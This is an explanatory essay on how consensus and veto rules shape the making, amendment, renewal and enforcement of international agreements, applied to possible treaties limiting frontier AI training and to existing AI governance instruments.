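# Consensus rules, single-state vetoes and the durability of international AI agreements

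## What can a single state block in an international agreement?

Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no state present formally objects. Each member can therefore veto a decision, stopping it even if every other state supports it. Much of the world's trade, climate and arms-control diplomacy uses this rule, including the main United Nations talks on weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers have begun to discuss agreements on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Drafters of such an agreement must decide how much a single state should be able to block, and at what stage.

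A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making and leaving one. Under its Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. States often consent by ratification, a formal act that follows signature and in many countries needs a vote in parliament. Any state may decline to join, but its refusal is a veto only where a rule makes its agreement a condition for everyone else's. Otherwise, the other states can go ahead without it.

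### Consensus, unanimity, majority and veto

Consensus differs from unanimity, though people often treat them as the same. Under unanimity every member has to vote in favour, so a state that abstains or is absent defeats the proposal. Consensus needs no vote. The treaty that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires only that "no Member, present at the meeting" formally objects, a definition that the South Centre's *Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) sets out for developing countries. A government that dislikes a text can therefore keep quiet or leave the room without blocking it. It can also let the text pass and then record its reservations, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, describes.

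Whether a single state can block a decision depends on whether the others can vote after it objects. In the UN General Assembly, an objector can only force a vote. Each member state has one vote, and a majority decides, or two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security, according to UNA-UK's *Model United Nations*. Losing such a vote is easier to accept because the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. The WTO's rules also permit a vote when consensus fails, but Van den Bossche (2025) points out in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that members have very seldom held one in thirty years; Ecuador's accession in the 1990s was one exception. For some WTO decisions, the rules provide no vote to fall back on, so a single objection is final.

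Only states named in the rules have a formal veto. In the fifteen-member UN Security Council, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member can abstain if it dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it. The ten other members have no individual veto.

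| Rule | One state abstains or stays silent | One state objects or votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Decision passes | Decision fails |
| Unanimity | Decision fails | Decision fails |
| Majority or two-thirds vote | Passes if enough others vote for it | Passes if enough others vote for it |
| Security Council, except on procedure | Passes with nine votes in favour | Fails if the objector is a permanent member |

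Weighted voting can also give a single state a veto. The International Monetary Fund gives larger economies more votes and needs 85% of the votes to amend its rules, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block an amendment alone. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, gives this example and reports that in the decades after the Second World War about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. These figures are a simplification, since one organisation may use different rules for its budget, its staff and its founding treaty.

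### One treaty, from agenda to enforcement

Suppose forty states, including the United States and China, want a treaty to limit the training of frontier AI. It would set a compute threshold, a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a system. Inspectors would visit data centres, and a council of all the parties would adjust the threshold over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyses a similar arrangement between China and NATO members.

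In a consensus body, one state can block a meeting's agenda, which delegates must adopt before they can discuss the treaty. Russia did this on 16 November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, during a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

A single state can also block the negotiating mandate, which tells delegates what to produce. Delegates with a mandate to "discuss" AI training can meet for years without having to write a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at the same conference Russia refused the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the new target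 date.

Once a text is drafted, states must adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not yet bind anyone. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption ordinarily requires the consent of all the states that took part in drafting. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If all forty states voted at a conference of their own, twenty-seven could adopt the treaty over the objections of thirteen. Inside an existing organisation, that organisation's own rules apply, and one objection may be enough to block adoption. In 2024 India kept an investment agreement completed by 126 members out of WTO law, although Van den Bossche notes that the agreement would have placed no obligation on India.

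A state can also block a treaty without objecting to anything, by failing to ratify it and so preventing it from entering into force, or becoming binding. Where the text contains no rule and the negotiating states have agreed none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires all of them to ratify before the treaty enters into force, so one slow parliament could hold up all forty. Drafters normally avoid this by specifying a number of ratifications. They may also require ratification by particular states, which gives each of those states a veto. They would have an obvious reason to do this for a limit on AI training, because few governments would accept the limit before they knew that the United States and China had accepted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally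 in the meantime, but under Article 25 any of them can normally end this for itself by announcing that it will not join.

Suppose the treaty does enter into force, and after two years the council wants a lower threshold. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment by default binds only the parties that accept it, so one reluctant state cannot stop the other thirty-nine from tightening the limit among themselves. But it can keep training at the old limit, and its competitors may then decide not to tighten theirs. A treaty can also set a stricter amendment rule. Amending the UN Charter, for example, requires the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to *Security Council* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

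If the council chooses its chief inspector by consensus, one party can block the appointment and leave the post empty while the treaty remains formally intact. Van den Bossche records that in April 2025 Colombia, on behalf of 130 WTO members, proposed for the 86th time to start filling seats on the organisation's appeals tribunal, and the United States blocked the proposal again.

If the limit on training must be renewed every five years, a single state can also block the renewal. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) recounts that WTO members had regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions since 1998, but it expired in March 2026 when they could not agree on an extension. In USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US government blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking what 164 members had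 accepted. The German broadcaster DW reported that Brazil objected in protest over a separate debate on agriculture. A state may therefore block a measure it has no objection to because it wants something from the other members on another subject. A frontier AI treaty with regular renewal dates would give its members the same leverage.

A single state can also block a collective response to a violation. Suppose inspectors find a training run above the threshold. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other parties can jointly suspend or terminate the treaty in response to a serious breach only if they agree unanimously, so one friend of the offender can prevent this. Each party may still suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, which a large secret training run plausibly would. No other state can veto that remedy, but it also releases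 the party that uses it from the limit. Finke notes that existing proposals envisage sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both hold vetoes. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures. States can also use procedure to avoid scrutiny. At the WTO, the United States prevented a panel from hearing Venezuela's complaint against US trade restrictions by blocking the agenda of the meeting that would have set the panel up.

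The effect of a veto depends on when a state uses it. A veto on the mandate prevents a rule from being made. Once the treaty is in force, a veto on amendments keeps the rule as it is, and a veto on renewal ends it. A veto can also protect a treaty. Article 54 allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all consent, so where the text provides no other way to terminate it, a single party can keep it in force by withholding consent.

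### What it means for an agreement to last

"Durable" can therefore mean that the agreement stays in force, that it keeps the parties that matter, or that its rules keep up with the technology. For frontier AI, the parties that matter are the few states where developers can train the most capable systems.

A treaty can remain legally in force after it has lost most of its practical effect. By default, under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force. If the United States and China both left the imaginary treaty, it could still bind the other thirty-eight parties, although it would have little left to regulate.

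The treaty could also keep all forty parties but become outdated. Finke points out that a cap on computing power does not halt progress, because better training data and algorithms continue to improve the systems that developers can build under it. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a system that would have required eight times the limit when the treaty was signed. To hold capability steady, the council would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level, and under consensus any party could block the cut. Letting a two-thirds majority decide would keep the threshold current, but the United States or China could then lose a vote on an industry it regards as vital, and either might leave or never join.

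If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also allows withdrawal, in narrow cases, after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that this might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Drafters who want a permanent treaty could leave out an exit clause, which helps keep the treaty in force on paper. However, governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to shift quickly, and Finke argues that a treaty which leaves them too little freedom makes violation more likely. The states whose compliance the treaty most needs may then stop complying.

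Willing states can go ahead without waiting for everyone by making a plurilateral agreement, which is an agreement among some members of a wider organisation that binds only those who join. However, the South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that even adding such an agreement to the WTO rulebook requires consensus.

An opt-out lets a state remain in an agreement while refusing a particular rule or amendment. It can keep a reluctant power in the agreement, but it exempts that power from what may be the most important limit.

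A sunset clause ends an agreement or measure on a set date unless the parties renew it. The clause makes the parties review ageing rules, but if renewal requires consensus, it also creates expiry risk, the chance that one state's objection ends something most parties want to keep.

Under default renewal, an agreement continues unless the parties decide to end it. This prevents a single objector from blocking renewal, but it also keeps outdated provisions in force.

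A withdrawal clause sets the terms on which a party may leave, usually including a notice period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty of unlimited duration, would require twelve months' notice. Finke recommends four months, so that members could still respond in time if an outsider began building a data centre to rival theirs.

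## Which international agreements on AI exist, and who decides them?

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a developer may train. Governments have written one broad treaty on AI, signed a series of summit declarations and created two UN bodies to study and discuss the technology. At the UN's annual general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

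| Instrument | Who takes part | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Mostly European states, with some others, including the United States, as signatories | Each state ratifies for itself; every party must accept an amendment | Binding on its parties once in force |
| AI summit declarations | Any invited government that chooses to sign | Each government signs or declines | None |
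| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | 193 member states | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority vote | Recommendations |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | The experts write the reports | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Discussion, with no power to make rules | None |
| Manchester Compact (a British proposal) | G20 members | Consensus | None, if it takes the form of a G20 declaration |

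### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

Under Article 30, the Convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The article does not require ratification by any particular state, so no single government can block the Convention from entering into force. It had still not done so by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. The low threshold also means five small countries could bring it into force without any state where developers train frontier AI. The United States can ratify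 a treaty only with the support of two-thirds of the senators present.

The Convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems, provide remedies for people whose rights the systems violate, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party makes that last judgement for itself. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence falls outside it. For private companies, a government can either apply the Convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore ratify the Convention without restricting what its frontier developers train.

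Adding a shared limit on training would be difficult, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. This is stricter than the default in the Vienna Convention, which lets willing parties amend a treaty among themselves. Any existing party can also block China from joining, because China took no part in the drafting and Article 31 lets the Council invite such states only if all existing parties consent.

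### Summit declarations and the states that declined

The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The host government circulates a text, and each of the other governments decides whether to sign it. A government's refusal to sign does not stop the others from issuing the declaration.

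In Paris in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China and India, backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation at the summit. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. It relied on voluntary initiatives, so the United States gave up very little by signing.

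According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), researchers on AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects on society, found in November 2026 that these declarations had neither legal force nor any effect on norms. They also found that attention at the summits had moved from safety to economic benefits. That is somewhat too harsh on the early summits. Bletchley led to a regular international scientific report on AI safety, and at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. But such promises do not legally bind the governments or companies that make them.

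### How the UN lost its consensus on AI

In 2024 the General Assembly could still agree on AI without a vote. The United States led the first resolution, in March, with 123 co-sponsors, including China. China led another in July, on helping poorer countries use the technology. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that both are non-binding and were adopted by consensus.

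The Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025 by a resolution summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes an annual report assessing existing research on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the resolution scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can give orders to governments or companies.

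When the Assembly considered the panel's forty members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative cited sovereignty and expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to a United Nations press release. Newsday reported that the Assembly approved the panel overwhelmingly, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. If the Assembly had required consensus, the American objection would have blocked the appointments.

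The vote in November 2026 was much more divided. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The text presents the UN as a forum where governments can discuss civilian uses of AI, and it also covers support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release of 25 November, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant and other Russian outlets report 42.

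China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar were among the states in favour, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) reports. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Norway were among those against. Their stated reasons, in EconoTimes' account, varied:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
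- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had discussed the substance.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom pointed to the vote itself as evidence that the text lacked consensus.

Russia answered that its draft would not duplicate existing processes. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the state outlet Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay important decisions, and that the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" dictating their digital future (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). This argument appeals well beyond Russia's allies. A UN advisory body had earlier found that 118 of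 the 193 member states, most of them developing countries, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026). Cuba told the committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. Some sympathetic states still had doubts. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to attend the next Dialogue properly.

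The 57 votes against are a poor measure of opposition to a UN role in AI, because European governments that voted for the panel in February voted against Russia's text in November, largely over its timing and its relation to other talks. The mandate is weak in any case. The 79 supporters make up about two-fifths of the UN's membership, and they won because abstentions do not count. If the rules had required two-thirds of the votes cast, as they do in the Assembly for important questions, the draft would have needed 91.

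The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. It has the same members as the committee, so the draft will probably pass again, and no opponent can veto it. The Assembly can hold a vote when an objection blocks consensus. In September, the United States and a few other countries prevented it from approving a declaration on pandemics by consensus, and in October it adopted the text by 153 votes to three, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports. The AI draft has more opponents, including the United States, the EU's members, Britain and Japan, which together have most of the frontier developers outside China and much of the industry that supplies their chips.

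### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. On 30 November, Andy Burnham argued in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that governments should agree to keep AI under human control, because systems that improve themselves without human direction may be close. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks on AI systems, reporting of risks and incidents, and uses of AI that benefit the public.

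The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, which makes it attractive for an agreement on AI, but it has no founding treaty or voting procedure. Its leaders make political promises in declarations issued by consensus, so any member that dislikes a passage on independent checks can insist that the others weaken or remove it. Chatham House, a British research institute, sees the same danger in the UN's consensus process, where negotiators risk settling for the weakest terms that everyone can accept.

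A determined host has some room to go ahead without consensus. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and objected to any leaders' declaration issued without its agreement, but South Africa, the host, and most other members adopted one anyway. Britain could also publish the Compact without an objector's support, or open it for signature outside the G20, as the AI summits do. But if the objector were the United States or China, the Compact would lack one of the two countries whose participation matters most.

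The G20's consensus rule could also delay AI legislation in Britain. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports Burnham's view that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. If his government waits for the G20, another member could delay the bill by holding up a non-binding G20 text.

### What the United States and China have said

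The United States has moved away from international rules on AI since it signed the Council of Europe's Convention under President Joe Biden. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Its votes on the panel and on Russia's draft fit that position, as does its signing of the New Delhi declaration, since that declaration gave no institution any authority.

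China argues for making AI rules through the UN. Mills reports that China's "Xiong'an Vision", released in October 2026, calls for UN-centred regulation of AI and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. However, the Russian draft that China voted for does not restrict training and leaves out military uses, so China's support for the UN as a forum does not imply support for a limit.

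Chatham House attributes the two countries' reluctance to their different interests. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept constraints through a treaty. China, in this account, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training processes or to model weights, the numbers that encode what a system has learned. If that is right, a change of policy in Washington would not be enough, because the two governments would still need a way to check each other's compliance that Beijing would accept. Some proposals rely on monitoring chips and data centres partly for this reason. Chatham House expects that a substantive system of rules may emerge only in response to a crisis.

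In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced this as a shared position, without a treaty or inspections, and it did not cover the training of AI systems.

### Where binding limits could come from

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for powerful models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce any risks it finds. The Act does not forbid training beyond that threshold. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments passed it, so no single government had a veto. According to Chatham House, France and Germany still lobbied successfully to weaken the requirements for the underlying models. The Act applies to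 foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but not to systems that developers train and use elsewhere.

The Council of Europe's Convention comes closest to being an international instrument that could set binding limits. Any party could block an amendment, but the Council's members could avoid that by drafting a separate protocol for willing states. The United States could not veto the protocol but could decline to join it. China would need an invitation, which any single party could block.

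The General Assembly cannot impose a limit on AI, but a majority there can launch treaty negotiations and adopt the finished text. Each state would then decide whether to ratify it. A single state could block the process if the Assembly sent the talks to a body that works by consensus, as governments have done with autonomous weapons, or if the negotiators chose to work by consensus.

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without ratification. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. It could in principle order similar laws on dangerous AI training, but any of the five permanent members could veto the order.

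The AI summits, the Global Dialogue and the Manchester Compact could supply wording and political support for a later treaty, but governments that wanted a binding limit would still have to negotiate and ratify it separately. The United States and China could also do this between themselves. No other government could block them, but either could end the talks by leaving.

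## Why do states keep the consensus rule, and what does it cost?

Any body that sets binding limits on AI will need a rule for making decisions. Governments have often chosen consensus for such bodies, knowing that a single objection can block a decision. Some scholars and diplomats think this drawback must be accepted to get states to comply. Others think consensus protects weak states, or that it hides the influence of strong ones.

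### The risk of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give the standard account of the trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. A person choosing the rule in advance faces two costs. One is the harm the group may do by deciding against that person's interests. This cost falls as the required number rises, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree. The other is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which grows with the required number. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

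Bargaining costs rise most steeply as the required majority nears unanimity. If a proposal needs the support of twenty-one states out of forty, its supporters can replace a state that asks for too much. If it needs all forty, they cannot replace anyone, so each state can try to claim most of the agreement's benefit in return for its consent. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn members to gain the most. They also count the bargains that a group never concludes as part of the cost, and suggest that in a large group the cost of unanimity might approach infinity.

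Suppose a government applies this reasoning to the imaginary forty-state treaty on AI training, in arbitrary units. It expects harm of 30 under simple majority voting, 12 under a two-thirds rule and none under unanimity. It puts the burden of deciding at 5, 10 and 60 respectively. The two-thirds rule has the lowest total, 22. But a government that feared losing its leading industry in a vote might put the harm at 100 under either kind of majority, and would then choose unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock allow for such cases, arguing that a rational person may prefer no collective action at all to a rule that falls much short of unanimity when a collective decision could take away something as basic as a property right.

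Unanimity protects a state only from the group's decisions. Buchanan and Tullock note that a person would also need a veto over other people's private actions to be safe from all harm by them. States have no such veto over one another, so a government can allow dangerous AI training without asking its neighbours. Under a consensus rule, it can also block the treaty that would restrain it. The rule therefore favours states that are content with the status quo.

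The theory also assumes that the group can make outvoted members comply. A city can collect taxes from a resident who voted against them, but few international organisations have comparable power over a state.

### Voting without an enforcer

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask which voting rule works best when no outside power can enforce the result. Their 2003 working paper contains the full model.

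In the model, N states face an endless series of yes-or-no proposals for joint action. Joint action works only if every state takes part, and it then gives each state a benefit B. Taking part costs a supporter L, which is less than B, and an opponent H, which is more than B. Each state knows only its own cost. The states choose the voting rule before they know which proposals they will favour. Every state has the same chance of favouring a proposal, and positions on one proposal do not help predict positions on the next. A benefit at the next decision is worth δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. If a state refuses to take part when the rule requires it, cooperation ends permanently.

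With an outside enforcer, the best rule would be to act whenever the supporters' gains exceed the opponents' losses. This happens once the number of supporters reaches N × (H − B)/(H − L), rounded up. Maggi and Morelli concentrate on cases where this threshold is more than half the members but not all of them, so the best rule is some form of majority.

Without an enforcer, an outvoted state can save H − B by refusing to take part. It complies only if cheating would cost it at least as much in lost cooperation:

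H − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

Here U is the average net benefit that a state expects from each future decision under the rule. Maggi and Morelli prove that states can sustain the best majority rule when δ is at or above a critical value. Otherwise, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity, which needs no enforcement because the states act only when all of them want to. A compromise such as a four-fifths majority does not help, because an outvoted state still has just as much to gain from cheating.

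In a simple example, three states each gain 10 from joint action, but the burden of acting is 4 for a supporter and 14 for an opponent. Each state is equally likely to be either, independently of the others, and action is worthwhile overall if at least two support it. Each state would gain an average of 1.75 per decision under majority voting, against 0.75 under unanimity. However, an outvoted state can avoid a net loss of 4 by cheating. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, the future cooperation it would lose is worth 7, so it complies. If δ is 0.5, that cooperation is worth only 1.75, so the state cheats and majority voting breaks down. Majority voting therefore requires a δ of at least about 0.70.

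In this model δ reflects how stable governments are and how often the organisation makes decisions. Majority voting is therefore easier to sustain in a busy organisation whose members expect to keep working together. It is also easier when members have similar preferences, which makes cooperation worth more to them, and when the winners can compensate the losers. If some issues matter much more than others, states may do best by requiring unanimity for sensitive questions and a majority for technical ones. The EU does roughly this. Most of its decisions need a majority, but foreign policy and the admission of new members need unanimity.

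A limit on frontier AI would be a sensitive question among rivals with different interests, so unanimity seems the better rule under Maggi and Morelli's model. But the basic model assumes that nobody benefits unless everyone takes part, which gives a supporter no reason to cheat. Under a limit on AI training, a state might gain most if the others stopped while it carried on in secret. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that even supporters may be tempted to cheat when a state can enjoy the benefits without taking part. Even a treaty that every party had sincerely accepted would then need inspections and penalties. The states in the model also vote afresh on each action, whereas a treaty still binds its parties after their interests change.

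The assumption that all states are alike is doubtful too. A powerful state may lose little if the organisation breaks up, so the others have less to threaten it with. Maggi and Morelli conjecture that the best arrangement might then give a veto only to the powerful states, as in the UN Security Council. An AI treaty designed this way would give vetoes to the United States and China but not to the other thirty-eight parties.

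### A shield for weak states or a cover for strong ones

The model predicts that organisations will move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, and never back. Trade diplomacy fits this prediction poorly. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, provided only for voting, according to Ehlermann and Ehring's *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). Its members gradually came to decide by consensus anyway, and in 1994 they wrote the practice into the WTO's rules.

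Developing countries are among the strongest defenders of the consensus rule. In a 2024 paper to the WTO, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group argued that consensus gives every country an equal say, whatever its political power or level of development. They even opposed a proposal to call for "responsible" consensus, in which members would promise to consider the interests of the whole system before objecting.

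Wolfe and Ungphakorn, in *Trade, Law and Development* (2025), offer a more practical defence. Governments have to sell a trade agreement to their parliaments and voters, and many need new legislation to carry it out. If WTO members outvoted the United States on farm subsidies and Congress refused to change the law, Washington would not comply. Wolfe and Ungphakorn expect the EU and China to do the same, and think that a series of such votes would destroy the organisation. Their argument is close to Maggi and Morelli's, and it also explains why powerful states support the rule. A 1994 US law, for example, makes it an American objective to keep the WTO deciding by consensus.

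Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, is much more sceptical that consensus makes states equal. He distinguishes two kinds of bargaining in the GATT and the WTO. When states bargain within the rules, each can hold out for a deal that makes it better off, and the gains are roughly even. When they bargain on the basis of power, they use leverage from outside the rules, and the result can be lopsided or leave some states worse off. For example, a large importer might hint that it will close its market to a small exporter that objects. If the exporter then stays silent, the meeting's minutes will still record a consensus.

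Steinberg finds that members launched rounds of trade talks by bargaining within the rules but concluded them by using power. The concluding stage matters more because it produces binding law. The United States and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, dominated the agenda. Steinberg argues that they kept the consensus rule partly because the discussions it requires showed them what other members would accept, which helped them draft proposals. He calls the system "organized hypocrisy" because it lets states honour the principle of equality while unequal power shapes the results.

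Wolfe and Ungphakorn agree that it is naive to claim consensus gives every country an equal say. They distinguish a country's material power, such as the size of its market, from the institutional power it gets from the rules. Consensus gives every member the institutional power to block, but a large country can use this power alone, while small ones usually have to act in groups. Since Steinberg wrote, India has succeeded in holding up WTO agreements, which suggests that a big developing country can also withstand pressure that would silence a small one.

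A veto's value to weaker states also depends on what they want. In November 2020 a group of academics and activists urged WTO members to vote on suspending some intellectual property rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. They objected that consensus allowed rich countries to block the waiver, which a three-quarters majority could have approved. A poor country can use its own veto to stop a new obligation it fears, but richer countries can also veto something it needs from them. Developing countries that want access to AI technology or money for computing could face the same problem in a consensus body.

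Consensus can still get weaker states better offers. In *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, Bond and Eraslan (2010) treat the proposed text as dependent on the voting rule. A proposer that needs everyone's vote has to make a more attractive offer than one that needs only a majority and can ignore the remaining voters. Under many conditions the voters are better off with unanimity, and sometimes the proposer is too, because a moderate proposal becomes more likely to pass.

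Gould (2016) argues that democratic governments also value consensus for its opacity, which lets them strike bargains away from public view. When a text is adopted by consensus, no recorded vote shows which governments supported it, so outsiders have to guess who resisted and what changed their minds.

Consensus is also hard to give up once a body has adopted it. Wolfe and Ungphakorn point out that almost every proposal for dealing with blocked decisions at the WTO would itself need consensus. The states that benefit most from the veto can therefore use it to block its removal.

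### What happens as the group grows

Suppose each state accepts a text with a probability of 0.99, and each decides independently. The chance that all n states accept is 0.99^n, which is about 0.90 for ten states and about 0.19 for the WTO's 166 members.

| Chance that each state accepts | All of 10 accept | All of 40 accept | All of 166 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
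| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Repeated decisions make the problem worse. If the council of the forty-state AI treaty had to adjust its threshold every year, and each state accepted each change with probability 0.99, the chance of passing five changes in a row by consensus would be about 0.13. Under a two-thirds rule, all five would almost certainly pass.

These numbers are a poor forecast because states do not decide independently. They belong to regional groups, follow allies and respond to the same events. If the 166 members formed ten blocs whose members always agreed with one another, and each bloc accepted with probability 0.99, the chance of consensus would again be 0.90. Negotiators also change a text to remove objections before asking for a decision, and they can pressure a holdout or offer it money, an exemption or help on another subject. Agreement is therefore more likely than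 the simple calculation implies.

When one government's settled policy is to object, repeating a proposal does little to improve its odds. The United States objected to all 86 proposals to fill the WTO's appeals tribunal, and none passed. If each proposal had an independent 19% chance of passing, about sixteen would have passed.

Some states object to an agreement only to win concessions on another issue. In 2014 India blocked the final text of a WTO agreement on customs procedures, although it had no complaint about the text. Wolfe and Ungphakorn recount that it wanted better terms on subsidies for public food stocks, and that the other members revised an earlier deal to satisfy it. In such cases, the chance of an objection depends partly on how much the other states would concede to remove it. A more valuable agreement can therefore attract more holdouts, as Buchanan and Tullock feared.

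Public promises can make such bargaining harder to settle. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. These declarations hold with some probability, much as a leader's promise to voters might. Under unanimity, an inefficient outcome is always possible, while an efficient one is possible only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to hold. A plausible explanation for the second condition is that negotiators have more reason to avoid an excessive demand if they know they will be held to it and it will wreck the deal.

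### What studies of many organisations have found

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) is the largest comparison of formal voting rules, covering 266 intergovernmental organisations. Forethought takes its figures on how common each voting rule is from this paper. According to Forethought, Blake and Payton found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity, and that how democratic the founding members were had no significant effect on the choice.

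The first two findings fit the theories reasonably well. Small groups reach agreement more easily, and states have more to lose from an unwelcome decision about security than from one about postal standards. One founder's fears can also determine the voting rule. The other members of the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers, accepted unanimity to bring in Australia, the only developed founding member, which did not want developing countries to outvote it.

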